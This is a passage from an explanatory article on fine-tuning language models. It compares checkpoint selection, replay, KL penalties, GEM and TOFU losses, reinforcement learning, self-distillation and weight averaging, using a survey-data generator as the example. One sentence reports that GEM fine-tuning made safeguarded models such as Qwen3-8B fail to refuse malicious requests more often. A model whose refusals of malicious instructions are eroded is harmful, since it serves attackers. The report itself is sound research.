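- **Filling in one missing answer.** The agency wants to predict how a respondent travels to work from the rest of that person's record. Variety doesn't matter, and epochs 8 and 20 are equally accurate. Epoch 8 is the better choice because it has kept more general ability and copies less.

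Validation loss would have selected epoch 3 for all three purposes.

### Why the test data must stay separate

The rare cases used to measure coverage, and any duplicate entries for the same people, must stay out of training, because a model can reproduce a training record by copying it. In the invented example, the model at epoch 20 reproduces 94% of the rare training records but only 12% of the held-out ones. An agency that tested only the training records would conclude that the narrowest model had the best coverage.

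Holding out these records means the model learns nothing from 4,000 unusual respondents. The agency could retrain on the whole survey for the chosen number of epochs, but it would then have no held-out rare records for checking the new model.

Developers also should not use the final test set to choose a checkpoint, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Suppose four checkpoints would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. If a developer tests them on 300 questions and the checkpoints' errors are independent, the best score will average about 72.7%, even though all four are equally good. Checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

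Chang and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their test questions in half. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Choosing the checkpoint using about 300 mathematics questions instead of 32 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by only 0.32 points.

If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test and the developer picks another, the test set has become part of the selection process. The developer then needs a new test set to evaluate the next checkpoint.

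## Which methods keep more of the pretrained model?

Replay has the clearest evidence of reducing forgetting without making a model learn less from its new data. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint can also recover lost variety with little loss of accuracy. The evidence for penalties, modified losses and training on a model's own outputs is more mixed. Any method that weakens the updates will keep more of the pretrained model, just as stopping earlier would, so methods can only be compared fairly at the same performance on the new task.

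### Replay

Replay mixes a little pretraining data into the fine-tuning set. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model needs. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them, in 1,500 runs, on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, legal documents and computer code. Each dataset had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture.

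From each run they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text of the new kind. The loss on pretraining text at that checkpoint followed a scaling law:

$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

- L⁰_pt is the loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning.
- D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. More data means more forgetting here, because the model takes more updates to reach its lowest held-out loss.
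- N is the number of parameters. Larger models forget less.
- p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture, and B measures how well it works. Since 1 + Bp multiplies N, replay reduces forgetting as much as a larger model would.
- A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. E is about 0.05 in every case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining and would raise the loss slightly even if all the text came from the pretraining set.

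For a 334-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 3 million tokens of code, the fitted constants give a middle term of 0.074 without replay and 0.014 with 1% replay. Using 1% replay reduces the middle term by a factor of about 2 for Wikipedia and about 28 for a set of mathematics problems, which is much less like the pretraining data.

The law's average error was a small share of the total loss, 0.49%, but forgetting is often a small share too. If the loss is 3, the error is about 0.015, as large as the middle term in the code example with replay.

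Models with more replay took longer to reach their lowest held-out loss on the new text, but that loss hardly depended on p, so replay did not work by making the models learn less. With 900,000 tokens of company emails, a little replay lowered this loss by slowing overfitting, while too much raised it.

Replay used little pretraining text. In one run with 1% replay, the model reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 updates, having seen only 600,000 pretraining tokens, all of them different. Bethune and colleagues also tested limited supplies of replay text, down to as few as 32,000 tokens. A small supply was still enough for the smallest model when the fine-tuning dataset was small. With a large dataset, training repeated the replay text so often that the model overfitted to that text too. A developer who adds epochs may therefore also need a larger replay set.

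These experiments measured loss, not benchmark scores or variety. The law describes models at their lowest held-out loss, so it does not predict forgetting in a model trained far past that point. General web text is also unlikely to protect everything the survey agency needs. It may preserve a model's general knowledge of English, but it rarely mentions things like a 78-year-old villager cycling to work.

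### When the pretraining data are unavailable

Many developers release a model's weights without its pretraining data. People fine-tuning such a model can instead use text that it generated before fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues used such text in their Spanish experiments and penalised changes to the model's predictions on it.

Penalising changes from the original model's full set of probabilities should protect more of the pretrained model than training only on text it generated. That text will contain few rare outputs, while the probabilities at each position also cover the words the model did not choose, and so contain some information about rare alternatives.

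Another approach, called re-invocation, repairs the model after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answers general prompts, and the developer trains it to match the original model's probabilities on those answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Re-invocation restored some of the lost abilities but did not bring the model back to its original level.

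A third substitute changes the fine-tuning answers. *iSDFT* (2026) describes a 2024 method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model writes its own target answers once and then trains on that fixed set. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which generates new answers throughout training.

### Penalties on weights and outputs

A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Developers can measure this movement in the weights or in the outputs:

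$$\text{weight penalty: } L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

$$\text{KL penalty: } L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights, π₀ gives the pretrained model's probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest weight penalty sets every F_i to 1. Elastic weight consolidation uses a larger F_i for weights that strongly affect the pretrained model's predictions. The KL penalty lets the weights move freely as long as the probabilities stay similar, but the developer has to run the pretrained model alongside the new one.

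For a single context with its own logits, the effect of the KL penalty is easy to calculate. If f_j is the frequency of output j in the training data, the total loss is lowest at

$$p_j = \frac{f_j + \lambda\,\pi_{0,j}}{1+\lambda}$$

If an output has a prior of 20% but never appears in the sample, ordinary training drives its probability towards zero. With the penalty at λ = 0.25, the probability settles at 4%, however many epochs follow. In the counting model of epochs, the weight of the prior kept shrinking, but the penalty keeps it fixed. The penalty protects impossible outputs as much as plausible ones, so it helps only where the prior was right.

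Based on Ali and colleagues' results for linear regression, a simple weight penalty may do little that early stopping does not, except that it keeps constraining the weights as training continues.

The best evidence on which kind of movement matters comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. This table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change could explain:

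| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as in the penalty above | 96% |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 93% |
| Weights, adjusted for their effect on old predictions | 58% |
| Internal activations (squared distance) | 55% |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

The researchers measured KL divergence only on the new task, so a developer could do the same without any old data. Some networks forgot little despite large changes in their weights, while others forgot a lot after small changes. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. These results suggest penalising changes in a model's outputs rather than its weights, but the experiment tested how well each measure predicts forgetting and did not compare models trained with the two penalties.

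### GEM and TOFU

GEM and TOFU replace the usual loss with one that puts less pressure on tokens the model already predicts confidently. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM, a method from 2024, has the same gradient as cross-entropy with a temperature:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{GEM}}}{\partial z_j} = p^{(\beta)}_j - f_j, \qquad p^{(\beta)} = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\beta), \quad 0<\beta<1$$

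The ordinary gradient is p_j − f_j. Because β is below 1, p^(β) is more confident than the model's actual probabilities, so GEM pushes a confident model less. For example, if the correct one of two options has a probability of 90%, setting β to 0.8 makes it 94% in the gradient, and the push on the correct logit falls from 0.10 to 0.06.

With unlimited training, GEM would give the same result as ordinary training followed by sampling at a temperature of 1/β. Its gradient vanishes when p^(β) equals f, which means that the model's own probabilities are proportional to f^β. Under both methods, an output missing from the data ends with zero probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops well before this limit, so the two methods can still produce different models. They trained for one epoch, and the difference may shrink with more.

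TOFU, their own loss, multiplies GEM's gradient at each token by a weight:

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

Here p is the model's probability for the correct token. With γ = 2, the weight is 1.07 when p is 1%, 1.22 at 10%, 0.60 at 50% and 0.03 at 90%. Training therefore concentrates on moderately difficult tokens. The weight comes from focal loss, which applies it to the ordinary gradient. Computer-vision researchers use focal loss when some classes are rare.

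Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions, with γ = 3 and β = 0.8 for TOFU. They then sampled ten answers to each of 129 short requests. Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases those answers share, so lower values mean more variety. A larger language model graded quality from 0 to 5. The table gives averages over the six models, along with accuracy on two multiple-choice knowledge tests. It includes λ-PR, another loss designed to increase variety:

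| Loss | Self-BLEU | Quality | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.1 | 3.57 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy | 43.6 | 4.13 | 69.7% | 57.1% |
| Focal loss | 27.8 | 4.03 | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| GEM | 25.9 | 3.98 | 70.0% | 57.2% |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 3.95 | 69.8% | 56.8% |
| λ-PR | 3.3 | 2.23 | 62.3% | 49.2% |

TOFU halved the overlap between answers, with a small drop in quality. In one example, the researchers asked a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model for a joke ten times. After ordinary fine-tuning, seven of the ten answers were versions of the same two jokes. After TOFU, most of the jokes were different from one another, though some made little sense.

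Knowledge scores after GEM or TOFU are almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, so they are not evidence that either method reduces forgetting of facts. Without scores for the base models, it is unclear how much any of the models forgot. GEM also made two models with existing safeguards more likely to follow malicious instructions. On one test, the share of such requests that Qwen3-8B failed to refuse was 54.4% with cross-entropy, 56.8% with TOFU and 61.9% with GEM.

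It is also unclear whether the extra variety required a special loss. All the models in the table were sampled at a temperature of 1, and the ordinary models might have done as well at a higher temperature or with less training. In mathematics, TOFU raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 38.6% of one test set with TOFU and 30.9% without it, with almost the same average success rate per attempt. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because the TOFU model was sampled at a temperature of 0.3 and the ordinary one at 1.0.

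Weighting tokens by probability alone also risks treating acceptable alternatives as errors. A correct word may have a probability of 10% because the model gives a wrong word too much probability, or because ten synonyms would all fit. TOFU gives both cases the same weight. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the correct token's rank with the rank expected from the model's uncertainty. Its formula gives the correct word a weight of 1.23 if it has a probability of 10% and a wrong word has 90%, but 0.99 if it is fifth among ten equally likely synonyms. The method aims to improve reasoning accuracy rather than variety, but the same distinction matters for a survey generator, which should not treat every plausible alternative answer as a mistake.

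### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just generated, which researchers call on-policy training. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, because the answers come from people or another model.

*RL's Razor* compares SFT with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, at equal performance on the new task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use with each method. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and older tasks. With GRPO, performance on older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT could match GRPO on the new task only with much more forgetting, especially in mathematics.

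One explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Keeping only the correct samples leaves the two correct answers at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is 0.22 nats, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of only the second answer could produce an equally accurate model, but the divergence would be 1.61 nats.

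To test the explanation, the researchers returned to the digit task, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depended on which answers the network learned, not on the algorithm.

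They also tested whether the benefit came from penalising wrong answers. Fine-tuning only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, which also penalises wrong ones. An off-policy method that penalised wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

Demonstrations from a similar model may reduce forgetting for the same reason. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much broader forgetting when Gemma 3 12B learned from a Qwen model's answers than when another Qwen model learned from them. The Qwen student was a base model, while the Gemma student had already been tuned to follow instructions, so similarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

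### Objections to the KL explanation

A larger KL divergence from the original model does not always mean more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. The two methods caused similar damage when the models had learned little of the new task, and SFT caused more only later in training. This is a reason to measure old abilities directly instead of relying on KL divergence.

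*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning does not always forget less than SFT. In a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, SFT could forget less if the starting distribution had a single peak. Reinforcement learning forgot less when the starting distribution had several peaks, a case the paper describes as closer to a language model.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a model choosing among several equally good answers and one bad answer. They prove that under common forms of reinforcement learning, the model eventually gives only one of the good answers unless the loss includes a KL penalty. A good answer that happens to come up more often is rewarded more often, which makes it more likely still. With a KL penalty, the good answers keep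 their original proportions, but the model cannot become more varied than it was at the start.

This seems to contradict the proof in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning finds the nearest correct solution without a penalty. The results probably differ because the proof treats each update as an exact reweighting of the model's probabilities, while Dang and colleagues account for the randomness in which answers the model samples.

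Keeping the pretrained model's proportions is not always desirable. If 10% of villagers cycle but the pretrained model gives cycling a probability of 2%, rewarding every possible record equally will not correct this. The agency needs the model to learn the survey's frequencies, and SFT is the direct way to do that.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation tries to get the benefits of on-policy training from ordinary demonstrations. In the 2026 version of SDFT, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also sees a demonstration, and training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its own answer towards the teacher's. The objective is

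$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

where x is the question and c the demonstration. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. They also update the teacher slowly during training, using a running average of the student's weights.

This works only if the teacher is both accurate and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5 7B got 42% of the examples right without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

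On tool use, science and medicine, the model learned more and forgot less with SDFT than with SFT. Its pass@k was also higher for every k up to 128, so SDFT did not improve accuracy by reducing the variety of answers. In another test, the researchers taught the model about natural disasters in 2025. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

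SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points with 7 billion and seven points with 14 billion. It worked poorly for teaching a model an entirely new way of answering, such as writing out its reasoning. A small GPT-2 survey generator would probably be a poor candidate, because it would learn little from an example in its prompt and would need to learn a new way of answering.

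Joshi and colleagues argue that much of SDFT's advantage came from how Shenfeld and colleagues chose the training settings. Shenfeld's team picked the version of each method that scored best on the new task, which can favour SFT runs with aggressive updates. When Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate and batch size for the second of two tasks, SFT learned both and kept its general abilities about as well as SDFT. They also revisited a case from *Retaining by Doing* and found that, with different settings, SFT on Llama 3.1 8B matched GRPO on the new task with almost no loss of older abilities.

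SDFT was less sensitive to the choice of settings, but it could also forget a lot for a small extra gain. Joshi and colleagues trained for two epochs throughout, so SDFT might still have an advantage with longer training. Their objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings.

A related method, SDPO, gives the teacher a solution or feedback on the student's answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that it learned a coding task with a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite in several settings. These are some of their scores after training on mathematics:

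| Model | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.7% | 62.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 44.7% | 62.8% | 80.8% |
| SDPO | 56.4% | 58.7% | 74.5% |

SDPO forgot more but also learned much more, so these scores alone do not show that its trade-off is worse. Training on four tasks in turn gave stronger evidence that it is. SDPO's mathematics score fell from 56.4% back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9%. A version with a faster-changing teacher fell to nearly zero on everything. GRPO ended above the original model in every category.

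Wang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A teacher that has seen a particular solution may favour its wording or format even when other answers are equally good. The student then moves further from the original model than it needs to reach the same success rate. Training a model on its own answers is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, because the targets for those answers can still be far from what the model would have written.

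### Averaging weights after training

Averaging an early and a late checkpoint, which worked well for Ruan and colleagues, is one case of a more general method. A developer can mix the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of any earlier version:

$$w = \delta\,w_{\text{early}} + (1-\delta)\,w_{\text{late}}$$

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced this method, WiSE-FT, for image recognition, using the pretrained model as the early version. It recommends δ = 0.5 by default. On a set of image tests, the best δ raised the average score by at most 0.4 points over that default.

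Dang and colleagues applied weight averaging to mathematical reasoning. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 worked solutions. Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) kept rising, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, peaked early and then fell for larger k. They then averaged the first epoch's checkpoint with later ones. With a suitable mixing weight δ, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the first. No single checkpoint achieved both, so averaging did more than undo some of the training.

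On 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model scored 5 to 7% higher than the last checkpoint when a vote or a separate scoring model picked one of several answers. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either the last checkpoint or an earlier one with a high pass@4.

Dang and colleagues explain the result by how errors are spread across problems. If e is the chance of getting a problem wrong in one attempt, then for two attempts

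$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - \bar e^{\,2} - \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

where ē is the average of e over all problems. If a model has a 50% chance of failing each of two problems, pass@2 is 75%. If it fails one 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time, the average is the same but pass@2 is only 59%. Long fine-tuning lowered the average error but made it more uneven. Averaging the weights reduced both the average error and its variance.

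Similar methods can reduce forgetting of other subjects. Wang and colleagues moved their mathematics model's weights halfway back towards their original values, keeping only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. The model's score on logic puzzles rose from 74.5% to 79.4% and its GPQA score from 58.7% to 61.6%, while its AIME score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%. The merged model still scored higher than the GRPO model on AIME, but slightly lower on the other two tests.

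### Why temperature is not a substitute

Raising the temperature also increases variety without further training, but Dang and colleagues found that it made errors more even only by raising the average error. If long training has erased the difference between two outputs, as in the survey example, raising the temperature cannot restore it.

Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model can recover a difference between plausible and impossible answers that later training erased, because the early version still has it. Suppose the early version gives a plausible answer a probability of 2% and an impossible one 0.01%, and later training moves both to 0.1%. The late version will then produce the two answers equally often at any temperature. If the logits change in proportion to the weights, averaging the two versions equally makes each answer's probability proportional to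 the square root of the product of its early and late probabilities. The plausible answer is then about 14 times as likely as the impossible one.

Real networks follow this rule only approximately, and it becomes less reliable as the two sets of weights move apart. For the survey generator, a checkpoint from the first epoch or two would be better to average with than the original GPT-2, which has never learned to write survey records. The agency could try several values of δ and test each average like any other checkpoint.
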